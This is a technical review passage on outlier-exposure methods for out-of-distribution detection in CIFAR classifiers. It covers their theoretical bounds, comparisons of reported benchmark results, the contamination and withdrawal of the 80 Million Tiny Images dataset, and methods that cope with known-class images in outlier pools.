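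DivOE, from *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation* (2023), alters only part of each batch of auxiliary images, extrapolating toward the known classes in several steps instead of one. It can use several step sizes in the same batch. It assumes that an altered image is still an outlier even when people can see the changes.

DOE, from *Out-of-distribution Detection with Implicit Outlier Transformation* (2023), alters the network's weights rather than the images. For a layer that multiplies its input x by a matrix W, changing the weights to W(I + A) gives the same output as keeping W and changing the input to (I + A)x. After a warm-up period, DOE searches for the weight change that makes predictions on the auxiliary images worst, by a measure that is zero only when all the predictions are uniform. It then computes the outlier penalty with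 the altered weights and the ordinary classification loss with the original ones. Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *W-DOE*, develop the same idea with a formal measure of how far the altered outliers extend beyond the auxiliary pool, and report better results than earlier methods.

DAL, by Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, alters the features that the last layer receives. For each auxiliary image, it starts with a tiny random change p to the features and takes ten gradient steps to increase

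$$\ell_{OE}\big(h(e(x) + p)\big) - \gamma\,\lVert p \rVert_1$$

where e(x) is the feature vector, h is the last layer and $\ell_{OE}$ is the uniform penalty. The second term makes large changes costly. If the average change exceeds a chosen radius ρ, the method raises γ, and if the average is smaller, it lowers γ. The network then trains toward uniform predictions on the altered features.

### What the guarantees cover

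Yao et al. and Wang et al. both support their methods with upper bounds on how badly a trained detector can do on unfamiliar outliers.

The most important term in the diverseMix bound is the shift error. Detectors that do as well as possible on the training data may still disagree about images that the pool lacks. The shift error is the largest disagreement, measured on test data, between any of these detectors and the best detector for the test data. Adding a new kind of outlier to the pool rules out some of these detectors and admits no new ones, so the shift error cannot grow. Yao and colleagues conclude that a more varied pool gives an equal or lower bound, and that blending images makes a pool more varied.

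Only a small part of this bound can be calculated, namely the error on the training images and the term for the number of training images. The shift error depends on the test outliers, which are unavailable during training.

The theorem only compares upper bounds on error, so the detector with the lower bound could still make more errors. The two bounds may also be equal, if the new images give the detector no information about the outliers it will meet. By the same argument, adding a class of pure noise could never worsen the bound, although noise is a poor auxiliary set in practice. For blending, Yao and colleagues assume that a mixture of two outliers belongs to neither of the original classes. The argument also requires that the mixture not belong to a known class, which is likely for most blends of photographs. The theorem concerns blending in general and does not explain the benefit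 of the adaptive weights.

DAL's bound uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that images must move to turn one distribution into another. Let W be this distance between the auxiliary set and the test outliers. With high probability,

$$R(\hat{w}) \;\le\; \min_w R(w;\rho) \;+\; \alpha L\,\max\{W-\rho,\,0\} \;+\; \varepsilon$$

Here $R(\hat{w})$ is the trained network's classification loss plus α times its uniform penalty on the test outliers. $R(w;\rho)$ is the same quantity with the penalty computed on the worst distribution within distance ρ of the auxiliary set. L limits how quickly the penalty can change as an image moves, and ε shrinks as the number of training images grows.

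Suppose W is 15. A radius ρ of 10 leaves a distance of 5 in the second term, and a radius of 15 or more removes that term. But the first term grows with ρ because the network has to handle harder outliers, some of which will eventually look like the known classes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. In their tests on CIFAR-100, training could fail when they combined a radius of 100 with very large search steps.

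The radius is a setting and the training loss can be measured, but W is unknown for the same reason as the shift error, and L is hard to calculate for a deep network. The bound limits a loss and does not directly limit FPR95. The method also differs from the theory because the algorithm measures distance between features, which change throughout training, and its ten gradient steps may not find the worst case.

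### How much of the gain survives a shared comparison?

Three papers ran several of these methods with the same network and pool. The table shows average FPR95 with CIFAR-100 as the known classes. The first two columns use six sets of test outliers and the last uses five of the same kinds:

| Method | Chen and colleagues (DenseNet, Tiny Images) | Yao and colleagues (DenseNet, ImageNet-RC) | Wang and colleagues (Wide ResNet, Tiny Images) |
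|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform targets | 49.2% | 19.5% | 43.1% |
| Energy margin | – | 19.3% | 36.3% |
| NTOM | 36.9% | 18.8% | – |
| ATOM | 32.3% | – | 37.8% |
| POEM | – | 15.1% | 34.8% |
| MixOE | – | 27.7% | – |
| DivOE | – | 18.9% | – |
| DOE | – | – | 41.0% |
| DAL | – | – | 29.7% |
| diverseMix | – | 8.5% | – |

Each paper's own method ranks first in that paper's column. Most of the older results in the middle column match those of Ming and colleagues to the second decimal place, so Yao and colleagues apparently copied them.

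These methods show smaller gains when other researchers run them. ATOM beat uniform targets by 17 points in its own paper but by 5 in the comparison by Wang and colleagues, where it did slightly worse than the energy margin with random images. POEM's advantage over the energy margin fell from 4.1 points to 1.5. In the comparison by Yao and colleagues, MixOE and DivOE both did worse than uniform targets on CIFAR-10, with 14.5% and 11.4% against 9.7%.

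DAL has the largest gain in the last column, at 13.5 points over uniform targets with the same loss and score. However, Wang and colleagues used the settings suggested for each earlier method but searched for DAL's own on validation data, over a grid of 7,200 possible combinations. Plain outlier exposure can also do better than its result in this column. Wu and colleagues got 37.8% from it with the same type of network and the same five kinds of test outliers, which matches ATOM's result. About five of DAL's 13.5 points could therefore come from a weak baseline.

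The choice of auxiliary pool makes a bigger difference than any of the methods. Training with uniform targets gave an FPR95 of 49.2% with Tiny Images and 19.5% with ImageNet-RC, both on a DenseNet, though other training settings may also have differed. There is little left to gain on CIFAR-10. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, ATOM, POEM and DAL all had an FPR95 between 2.7% and 2.8%, compared with 4.7% for uniform targets.

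Near outliers remain difficult. Wang and colleagues also tested CIFAR-10 classifiers on CIFAR-100 images. FPR95 was 29.4% with uniform targets, 29.8% with DOE, and 35.1% with POEM, even though POEM selects the auxiliary images closest to the boundary. DAL lowered FPR95 to 25.5%, but its AUROC was 94.3%, almost the same as the 94.2% with uniform targets.

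## What was in 80 Million Tiny Images, and how was it cleaned?

Uniform targets worked much better with ImageNet-RC as the auxiliary set than with 80 Million Tiny Images, possibly in part because of what Tiny Images contains. The CIFAR datasets are samples of Tiny Images, so using it as outliers for a CIFAR classifier requires first removing the classifier's training and test images.

### The collection

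*80 million tiny images*, by Torralba, Fergus and Freeman, describes a dataset of 79,302,017 images from the web, each stored in colour at 32 × 32 pixels. They collected the images by searching image search engines for the non-abstract nouns in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Each image is labelled with the word used to find it, and there are 75,062 different words. According to the slides *large data small codes* (2008), the project queried seven search engines over about nine months and downloaded 97,245,098 images, of which 18% were duplicates. The final collection averages about 1,060 images per word.

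Many of the words are proper names. The list starts with entries such as "a-bomb", "aardvark", the Danish city of Aalborg and Arthur Conan Doyle. This breadth is useful because outlier exposure works better with a varied pool. The labels are unreliable because they record only which search returned each image. Outlier exposure ignores them, but they matter for finding and removing a particular class.

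CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 share no images or classes, but Barz and Denzler note in *Do we train on test data?* that both come from Tiny Images. The two datasets contain 120,000 images, or 0.15% of the collection. A million images drawn at random from the raw collection for fine-tuning would therefore include about 1,500 CIFAR images, about 250 of them test images.

For a CIFAR-10 classifier, any CIFAR-10 images in the auxiliary set are in-distribution, so training the network to make uniform predictions on them works against its main task. CIFAR-100 images often serve as test outliers, so training on them makes detection look better than it would be on unfamiliar images.

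### Removing listed images

Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR images from 80 Million Tiny Images in 2018. *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.tinyimages*, from the open-source outlier detection library pytorch-ood, is based on their code and shows how the removal works.

The collection is a single file with 3,072 bytes per image, one for each of three colours at each of 1,024 pixels. To load image i, the program jumps to byte 3,072 × i and reads the next 3,072 bytes. A separate text file lists the positions of the CIFAR images. If the requested position is on that list, the program draws random positions until it finds one that is not. Positions in the list start at 1 and the program's start at 0, so the program first subtracts 1 from every entry. Without that step, it would skip the image after each CIFAR image and keep most of the CIFAR images themselves.

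This method is fast, but it never compares pixels. If a second search returned the same photograph with a slightly different crop or colour balance, that copy has its own position in the file, so it stays in the pool.

*Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting* (2020) reports that the 2018 removal left duplicates behind. Its stricter procedure removed 24,000 duplicates of CIFAR-10 test images and 60,000 duplicates of CIFAR-100 test images, in addition to everything the 2018 removal had picked out. Each test set has 10,000 images. Even if the counts include the test images themselves, removing only the images at known CIFAR positions would leave about 14,000 copies of CIFAR-10 test images and 50,000 copies of CIFAR-100 test images in the pool.

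These 60,000 copies make up less than 0.1% of the collection, so random sampling rarely picks them. They are a bigger problem for methods that select the hardest auxiliary images.

### What counts as a copy?

Barz and Denzler looked for duplicates within the CIFAR datasets themselves. They trained a small network on the training images and used its features to find the nearest training image for each test image. One person then inspected the pairs, closest first, and stopped after 20 in a row showed different things. The pairs fell into these categories:

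- **Exact duplicate:** almost all pixels are approximately identical.
- **Near-duplicate:** both images come from the same camera shot, but with different colours, scale or position.
- **Very similar:** the images are different, but the difference is visible only at a second glance.
- **Different:** everything else.

Barz and Denzler found 286 duplicates of CIFAR-10 test images in the training set and 39 more within the test set, which together make up 3.25% of the test set. In CIFAR-100, they found 891 duplicates in the training set and 104 within the test set, or about 10%. Most were near-duplicates. CIFAR-10 had no exact duplicates, so a search for identical images would have missed all of them. Barz and Denzler also mention an earlier estimate of 8% for CIFAR-10, more than twice their own, so the count depends on who does the search and how.

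These duplicates turned up in training sets of only 50,000 images, so the other 79 million images in the collection could contain far more of them.

Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new images to make the cleaner ciFAIR test sets. The new images also come from Tiny Images, but a list of the original CIFAR images' positions in that dataset does not cover them. CIFAR-10.1, another new test set from the same source, has the same problem. *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting* describes also removing copies of CIFAR-10.1 images when training CIFAR-10 models.

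### Searching 79 million images

Nobody can inspect 79 million images by eye, so large-scale removal needs an automatic rule. The rules in use disagree widely about how many copies of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images exist:

| Rule | Images removed |
|---|---|
| Pixel distance below 7.84 | 13.5 million |
| GIST distance up to 0.28 | About 1 million |
| Several steps, starting with pixel distance below 3.0 | 24,000 |

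The first rule comes from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), the second from *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), and the last from the self-training paper. GIST is a short numerical summary of an image's overall layout.

Pixel distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences over all 3,072 pixel values, each between 0 and 1. If two photographs show the same pale sky, but one includes a small bird that covers 5% of the picture and differs from the sky by 0.5 in every value, the images are 6.2 apart and count as copies under the 7.84 rule. Brightening every value in a photograph by 0.15 puts it 8.3 from the original, so the two versions count as different pictures.

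In the self-training paper, almost none of the images that the 7.84 rule excluded were true duplicates, and many had little variation or were close to a single colour. The 3.0 threshold avoids most of these mistakes but misses more real copies, such as one that is only 0.06 brighter than the original.

All three papers took extra training images of the known classes from Tiny Images, so a leaked test image would help the classifier. The first version of *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* removed only exact duplicates, and its accuracy on adversarial images came out roughly 0.5 to 2% higher in every experiment. In outlier exposure, a leaked test image would instead teach the network to be unsure about that image.

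Deduplication also usually checks the pool only against the test set. This makes sense if the aim is a fair test, but near-copies of training images can stay in the pool, and the network is then trained to be both confident and unconfident about almost the same picture.

### Removing whole classes

Removing every duplicate of a CIFAR-10 image still leaves other photographs of the CIFAR-10 classes, such as dogs.

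The search words give a rough idea of how many such pictures there are. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* counts 78,712,306 images whose search words do not appear in CIFAR-10, which leaves about 590,000 whose words do. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* uses a longer list that includes narrower terms for each class, such as dog breeds. That list matched about 2 million images after deduplication, about half of them for dogs and only about 50,000 each for deer and frogs.

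By these counts, between 0.7% and 2.5% of the pool belongs to CIFAR-10 classes. A million random images would include roughly 7,000 to 25,000 of them, but only 1,500 exact CIFAR images. Removing the listed images therefore eliminates only a small part of the contamination.

The two counts rely on search words, which don't always match the pictures. A search for "frog" may return a toy or a cartoon, and a real frog may appear under "pond". A classifier can sort the images by their content instead. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* describes a network trained to recognise the ten classes plus an eleventh for the rest of Tiny Images. The researchers ran it on the collection and took the 50,000 images it classified most confidently in each of the ten classes, which gave them half a million new training images, ten times as many as CIFAR-10 has.

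Other researchers took images of dogs and trucks from the same collection that was used for outlier exposure, so the raw collection is not a clean set of outliers. The two uses are compatible because those half a million images are only 0.6% of the pool.

Using a classifier to remove known classes would also throw out wolves that it mistakes for dogs, and these near outliers may be some of the most useful images in the pool. It would also leave in any dogs that it fails to recognise.

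CIFAR-100's classes are harder to remove from the collection because they include girls, women, boys and men. Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large image datasets*, quote the creators' estimate that 23% of the images in the collection have people in them, so removing these classes completely could mean discarding about 18 million images.

Leaving them in may do damage. In *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020) gradually changed images to raise a network's confidence in a chosen class, and checked whether recognisable features of that class appeared. With CIFAR-100, most of the failures involved those four classes. Augustin et al. suspect that the many people in the auxiliary set are partly responsible, since training had pushed the network toward uniform predictions around those images, but they did not test this by removing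 the people.

### The withdrawal

The creators withdrew the collection at the end of June 2020, shortly after the audit by Prabhu and Birhane appeared. The audit is mainly about ImageNet, but it also found racist and misogynistic slurs among the Tiny Images labels. The slurs came from WordNet, and the project had used them as search terms like the other words. Prabhu and Birhane point out that nobody had audited the collection before. VentureBeat reported that nearly 2,000 images were labeled with a racist slur, and that other labels included "rape suspect" and "child molester".

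Torralba, Fergus and Freeman took the collection offline. In a letter on an MIT website, they apologised and asked researchers to stop using the collection and delete their copies. They did not try to repair it because the images are so many and so small that people would struggle to check them by eye. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) uses the case to illustrate the limits of big data, since a small number of bad images can cancel out the advantage of size.

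Outlier exposure does not use the labels, so the offensive ones have no direct effect on it, but there are other objections to using the dataset. The people in the photographs did not agree to be included, and researchers who go on using the collection keep copies of it in circulation.

Switching to another pool solves only part of this. By Prabhu and Birhane's count, no images in Tiny Images, ImageNet, Open Images or Places were collected with consent. Open Images relies on Creative Commons licences, which they argue cover copyright but not privacy. ImageNet, like Tiny Images, takes its categories from WordNet. According to VentureBeat, ImageNet's creators found in 2019 that 1,593 of its 2,832 categories of people were potentially offensive, and said they planned to remove them. Hendrycks and colleagues had used the 22,000-class version of ImageNet as their other auxiliary set.

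### The 300,000-image subset

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich offer a smaller replacement alongside the code for their 2018 paper. It has 300,000 random images from Tiny Images, about 0.4% of the collection. They removed images that belong to CIFAR, Places or LSUN classes, and images with "divisive metadata", which presumably means offensive search words.

The first two removals solve different problems, depending on the classifier:

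| Images removed | CIFAR-10 classifier | CIFAR-100 classifier |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classes | Known classes | Near test outliers |
| CIFAR-100 classes | Near test outliers | Known classes |
| Places and LSUN classes | Far test outliers | Far test outliers |

Removing known classes from the pool reduces contamination, and removing the classes of test outliers makes the test fairer. In 2018, the test outliers for an SVHN classifier included images from CIFAR-10, Places365 and LSUN, none of which belong to its known classes. The 2018 pool excluded only the CIFAR images, so it very likely still included many scenes like those in Places365 and LSUN.

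Hendrycks and colleagues do not mention removing pictures of textures or house numbers, although Textures and SVHN are standard test outliers for CIFAR classifiers. They also do not explain how they identified the classes they removed. If they relied on search words, some frogs probably remain among the images found by searching for "pond". Users cannot easily check, because the version that pytorch-ood loads contains the pixels but not the search words or the images' positions in the original file.

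Using a smaller pool should worsen detection only slightly, because 50,000 random images worked almost as well as the full collection in 2018. In *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), uniform targets with the subset gave an average FPR95 of 47.0% on CIFAR-100, compared with the 49.2% that Chen and colleagues had reported with the full collection. The experiments may differ in other ways, but nothing suggests that the extra 79 million images are needed.

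The 300,000-image subset still comes from the withdrawn collection, and whether the creators' request not to use the collection also covers the subset is a matter of judgement. Researchers kept using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which come from the same collection, but people checked those images by hand, whereas the subset is a filtered random sample. In pytorch-ood, the loader for the full collection has a warning that the creators discourage its use, but the loader for the subset has none.

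### What researchers use now

Some researchers switched from Tiny Images to OpenImages for their main experiments soon after the withdrawal. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) supports the withdrawal and uses a downscaled version of OpenImages for its CIFAR classifiers. In 2022, Bitterwolf and colleagues used 8,945,291 OpenImages photographs resized to 32 × 32 pixels. Both papers still include results with Tiny Images in an appendix. According to the 2021 paper, this is because all earlier work had used the collection and a comparison would otherwise be impossible.

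Others switched to the subset. Tamang and colleagues used it in 2024, and *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection* shows it was still in use at the end of that year. The 2026 papers on AOE and RecOE instead took their auxiliary images for CIFAR classifiers from Tiny ImageNet, which is unrelated to Tiny Images despite its name. Results from different years therefore often use different pools, so a lower FPR95 in a newer paper may come from the pool instead of the method.

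## What happens when the outliers include images of the known classes?

Cleaning rarely removes every picture of the known classes from a large pool, so the penalty also pushes the network toward uniform predictions on some images it should recognise. In experiments, a little contamination hardly affects detection, but very heavy contamination can make detection worse than it would be without the pool. Known-class images also turn up among the test outliers, where they make good detectors score lower than they should.

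### What an ideal network would do

The formula for the optimal prediction shows how much confidence contamination costs. Suppose a share e of the pool shows known classes, in the same proportions as the labelled data, and that these images look just like the labelled ones. An image that clearly shows one class, and does not resemble the real outliers, is then e times as common in the pool as in the labelled data. Its optimal confidence is

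$$\frac{1 + \lambda e/K}{1 + \lambda e}$$

With λ = 0.5 and ten classes, this gives:

| Share of known-class images in the pool | Optimal confidence |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.996 |
| 10% | 0.957 |
| 50% | 0.82 |
| 90% | 0.72 |

These figures are calculations for an ideal network, not measurements.

Contamination does more damage when it is concentrated in one class. If 10% of the pool shows dogs and the rest shows no known class, dogs are as common in the pool as in CIFAR-10. The optimal confidence for dogs falls to 0.70, while it stays at 1 for the other nine classes. In a classifier with 100 equally common classes, each class makes up only 1% of the labelled data, so a class that made up 10% of the pool would have an optimal confidence of about 0.18.

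The raw Tiny Images collection is a milder case. By the search-word count in the previous section, dogs make up about 1.3% of it, so the optimal confidence on dog images would be about 0.95, compared with more than 0.99 for deer and frogs.

In an ideal network, contamination spread evenly across the known classes would barely affect detection. It would lower the confidence of all clear known-class images by the same amount, so single-class images would rank the same against outliers. Accuracy would not change, because the uniform target adds the same amount to every class. Uneven contamination can change the ranking, since a dog with confidence 0.70 would look more like an outlier than an odd vehicle with confidence 0.80. Real networks get worse at both detection and classification even when the contamination is spread evenly.

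### Contaminating a pool on purpose

Fukuda and Aizawa (2024), in *Taylor Outlier Exposure*, measured the effect by mixing known-class images into a clean pool. They trained on half of the CIFAR training images with their labels and hid the other half, without labels, among the 300,000 cleaned Tiny Images. Each batch had 128 labelled images and 128 from the mixed pool, in a fixed ratio. They started from a trained Wide ResNet 40-2, fine-tuned it for 50 epochs and scored images by energy. These are average FPR95 figures over six sets of test outliers, with in-distribution images as the positive class:

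| Share of known-class images in the pool | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.3% | 50.1% |
| 10% | 4.6% | 50.5% |
| 25% | 5.2% | 52.5% |
| 50% | 6.6% | 57.8% |
| 90% | 16.8% | 78.0% |
| 95% | 28.1% | 82.3% |
| No pool | 33.4% | 74.7% |

When 10% of the outliers are images of the known classes, performance drops by less than half a point. This suggests that the few per cent in Tiny Images do little harm when outliers are sampled from it at random during training. At 90%, the CIFAR-100 classifier performs worse than one trained without outliers.

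Raising the contamination adds known-class images to each batch and also leaves fewer real outliers. At 95% contamination, a batch contains only about six real outliers, so some of the decline may come from having too few. But a shortage of outliers alone would be unlikely to make the network worse than one trained without the pool, so the known-class images probably do harm too.

*Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues, 2022) introduced this design and found a similar pattern. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, the FPR95 of plain outlier exposure, averaged over five sets of test outliers, was 45.0% with a clean pool, 53.1% at 50% contamination and 73.6% at 90%. Accuracy was 76.0% before fine-tuning, 75.0% after fine-tuning with the clean pool, and between 72.9% and 73.6% with the contaminated pools.

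### A penalty that ignores confident predictions

Known-class images do so much damage partly because a trained network is already confident about them, and the uniform penalty is largest for confident predictions. Fukuda and Aizawa confirmed this by comparing 10,000 images from CIFAR-10 with 10,000 from the clean pool. The penalty was mostly higher on the CIFAR-10 images.

Their method, TaylorOE, weakens the push on very confident predictions. It replaces the logarithm in the penalty with the first t terms of its Taylor series, which writes a function as a sum of powers:

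$$-\log p = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^n}{n}$$

When p is close to 1, a few terms are nearly exact. When p approaches 0, the logarithm grows without limit, but the shortened sum does not. With 30 terms, it never exceeds about 4.0.

Take a ten-class network with one favoured logit and the other nine at 0. The table shows the derivative that pushes the favoured logit down:

| Favoured logit | Confidence | Uniform penalty | TaylorOE, 30 terms |
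|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.90 | 0.001 |

A network trained this way still learns from images it is unsure about, but almost nothing from images it is certain about. The same is true with an entropy penalty. This is a weakness when the outlier pool is clean, but it protects the known classes when the pool includes images of them.

The published formula divides by n factorial, but the series for the logarithm divides by n. With factorials, the terms shrink so fast that any t above about ten would give practically the same loss. Fukuda and Aizawa tried values of t from 30 to 300 and found that the choice affects detection, so their code probably uses the correct series.

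On CIFAR-100 at 90% contamination, TaylorOE had an FPR95 of 50.9%, compared with 78.0% for plain outlier exposure. Not all of this gain comes from tolerating contamination, because TaylorOE was also better with a clean pool, at 41.5% against 50.1%. Contaminating 90% of the pool increased FPR95 by about 9 points for TaylorOE and about 28 for plain outlier exposure. On CIFAR-10, the two methods were almost equal with a clean pool, and TaylorOE's lead grew to 16.7 points at 95% contamination.

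The best number of terms, t, depends on the number of classes and the level of contamination, and both that level and its effect are hard to know in advance. In a finer search on CIFAR-10, with iSUN as the test outliers, 20 terms worked best at 90% contamination and 30 at 50%. On CIFAR-100, the best value was 300, the largest tested, so a higher one might do better.

TaylorOE also ignores real outliers that the network wrongly classifies as known classes with high confidence. Fukuda and Aizawa suggest this is why it combines poorly with DivOE, which alters auxiliary images to make them harder. At 50% contamination on CIFAR-100, adding DivOE raised TaylorOE's FPR95 from 45.5% to 47.6%. It also raised the FPR95 of plain outlier exposure, from 54.6% to 56.9%.

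### Sorting the pool during training

Another approach is to find the known-class images in the pool and train on them as labelled data. *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses the whole Tiny ImageNet training set as the pool for its CIFAR classifiers. Six of the set's 200 classes are dog breeds and three are kinds of cat. Dogs therefore make up about 3% of the pool, which would lower the optimal confidence for CIFAR-10's dogs to 0.88.

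Yang and colleagues define the distribution by what an image shows, so a dog from Tiny ImageNet is in-distribution for CIFAR-10. Their method, unsupervised dual grouping (UDG), repeats these steps in every epoch:

1. It computes the features of all labelled and pool images and clusters them into 1,000 groups for CIFAR-10 or 2,000 for CIFAR-100.
2. It finds groups in which labelled images of one class make up more than 80%.
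3. It gives that class's label to the pool images in those groups and adds them to the labelled set.
4. It trains toward uniform predictions on the rest of the pool.

For example, if a group contains 42 labelled dogs and eight pool images, the labelled dogs make up 84% of it, which is above the required 80%, so the eight images join the dog class. UDG sorts the pool again in the next epoch, so an image that joined the wrong class can leave it. From the second epoch on, images that joined a class also count toward the 80%, so mistakes can still affect later groupings. Another output learns to predict each image's group, which is meant to improve the features.

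With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the average FPR95 was 58.3% for ordinary training and 50.5% for plain outlier exposure. Moving known-class images out of the outlier pool lowered it to 40.9%, and adding the extra output lowered it further, to 36.2%. Accuracy fell from 94.9% to 91.9% with plain outlier exposure and was 92.9% with the full method. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the known-class images but did not test a pool without them.

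The filter worked less well on CIFAR-100. FPR95 fell from 80.1% to 75.5%, but accuracy also fell, from 70.5% to 68.5%, further below the 76.7% reached with ordinary training. This may be because groups of images are harder to assign correctly when there are more classes with fewer images each.

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that UDG makes too many mistakes because it has to call every image either known or an outlier. Their method, PSA, adds a third option and leaves doubtful images out of training. It first trains on labelled images for 30 epochs, then sets two thresholds from those images' energies. On CIFAR-10:

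- A pool image with lower energy than 90% of the labelled images joins the class that the network predicts for it.
- A pool image with higher energy than 70% of them counts as an outlier.
- PSA discards anything in between for that epoch.

If the known-class images in the pool had the same energies as the labelled ones, PSA would label 10% of them, discard 60% and still treat 30% as outliers. The thresholds therefore reduce contamination a good deal but do not remove it. PSA also pulls images of the same class together in feature space, treating all the selected outliers as one more class. After 200 epochs, it trains again for another 200 with the final selection.

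| Method | FPR95, CIFAR-10 | FPR95, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 50.5% | 80.1% |
| UDG | 36.2% | 75.5% |
| PSA | 13.1% | 60.4% |

PSA's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.5%, slightly above the 94.2% for ordinary training. The discarding step seems to matter, because FPR95 was 20.5% without it and 19.0% without the second round of training. However, the first two rows match the results of Yang and colleagues, who trained for only 100 epochs. In the longer setup of Peng and colleagues, ordinary training reached an FPR95 of 46.0% on CIFAR-10, better than the outlier exposure figure in their table, so some of PSA's lead probably comes from longer training.

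Other methods keep all the images but weight them differently, or extract only the likely outliers. *C-WOE* (Lan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses clustering to give real outliers more weight in the loss and known-class images less, and updates the weights during training. This avoids a firm decision about each image, but a known-class image with a small weight still pushes the network in the wrong direction. *Medix* (Abbas, Falahati and colleagues, 2025) looks for outliers using the median of gradient statistics, which a few extreme images hardly change. It then trains a separate detector on those outliers and the labelled data.

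### Learning from images a classifier meets in use

A classifier in use receives a stream of unlabelled images, most of which may show known classes. These images cost almost nothing to collect, and the outliers among them may resemble future outliers more closely than a web collection does. WOODS, the method of Katz-Samuels and colleagues, learns from such a mixture without deciding which images are outliers. It trains the network to accept as few of the unlabelled images as possible, under two constraints:

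- The detector may reject at most 5% of the labelled images.
- The classification loss may be at most twice that of the original classifier.

Suppose 90% of the unlabelled images show known classes and look like the labelled images. A detector that must accept 95% of the labelled images should also accept about 95% of these. If it accepts every outlier too, it accepts about 95.5% of all the unlabelled images. It can lower that to about 85.5%, but only by rejecting outliers, because rejecting more known-class images would also mean rejecting too many labelled ones.

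The detector thresholds the network's energy at zero. Training replaces this yes-or-no decision with a smooth loss so that gradients exist. It also adds a penalty for each broken constraint and increases that penalty's weight if the constraint is still broken at the end of an epoch.

Katz-Samuels and colleagues prove, for two classes, that this approaches the best detector trainable on pure outliers, as long as the network is not too flexible. The error term is proportional to 1/π, where π is the share of outliers in the mixture, so it is 20 times larger with 5% outliers than with pure outliers.

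The results follow that pattern. In the experiments by Fukuda and Aizawa, WOODS lost performance with contamination, but much less than plain outlier exposure:

| Share of known-class images | CIFAR-10, WOODS | CIFAR-10, TaylorOE | CIFAR-100, WOODS | CIFAR-100, TaylorOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.4% | 4.3% | 47.8% | 41.5% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 5.2% | 48.0% | 42.8% |
| 90% | 11.9% | 8.7% | 59.9% | 50.9% |
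| 95% | 17.8% | 11.4% | 65.9% | 61.3% |

In their own tests, Katz-Samuels and colleagues found that WOODS kept CIFAR-100 accuracy between 75.3% and 75.9% at every level of contamination, close to the original 76.0%. With a clean pool, it had no advantage over plain outlier exposure, averaging an FPR95 of 46.6% compared with 45.0%.

WOODS depends on the known-class images in the stream looking like the labelled ones. If a camera starts producing blurry pictures, the constraint on labelled images does not cover blurry pictures of dogs, and training may teach the detector to reject them. The CIFAR experiments cannot test for this problem because the known-class images in the stream come from the same dataset as the labelled ones. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) applies WOODS to photographs of plant diseases, but it also creates its "wild" data artificially, by mixing held-out plant images with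 photographs from ImageNet-O, a set of difficult ImageNet outliers.

### Known-class images among the test outliers

When a test outlier shows a known class, a detector that correctly accepts it is marked wrong. Yang and colleagues counted such images in the usual outlier test sets for CIFAR classifiers. In Tiny ImageNet, 1,207 of 10,000 test images show a CIFAR-10 class and 2,502 show a CIFAR-100 class. LSUN's 10,000 scenes include only two images of CIFAR-10 classes but 2,429 of CIFAR-100 classes. Their benchmark treats these images as in-distribution, so a good detector has to accept them.

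The energy score on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier had an FPR95 of 1.6% on the older Tiny ImageNet test and 50.6% on the new one. Switching to a different part of Tiny ImageNet raised the figure to 22.8%, shrinking the images with a smoother method raised it to 45.6%, and relabelling added only the last five points. The older shrinking method left the outliers grainy, so detectors could recognise them from the grain rather than the content.

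The problem is larger for classifiers with ImageNet's 1,000 standard classes, which cover much of what people photograph. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the common test sets and counted those that show a known class, leaving out unclear cases:

| Test outliers | Images that show a known class |
|---|---|
| Places (a 50-class subset of Places365) | 59.5% |
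| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB, easy part | 53.4% |
| SSB, hard part | 41.6% |
| COOD | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% |
| 360 classes from an older ImageNet | 26.9% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of these images come from classes that duplicate a known one, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. Others show a known object by accident, like the zebras in the "striped" category of Textures. Removing overlapping classes by name removes only the first kind. In a version of Textures without four overlapping categories, 20% of the images still belonged to known classes.

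A perfect detector that accepts 95% of in-distribution images would accept about 57% of the Places set, so its FPR95 could not fall much below that. Better detectors may be penalised more, because they recognise known objects that weaker ones miss. In one example, a vision transformer recognised a pole beside an empty desert road and accepted the image, which counted as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 recognised nothing and rejected the image, which counted as correct.

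Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein retested a vision transformer after removing the known-class images. On Species, FPR95 fell by 25.6 points with the maximum softmax probability and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis distance, which scores an image by how far its features lie from those of the known classes. The known-class images had therefore made the difference between the two detectors look smaller than it was. For one strong detector, more than 85% of the apparent errors on Species were images containing known objects.

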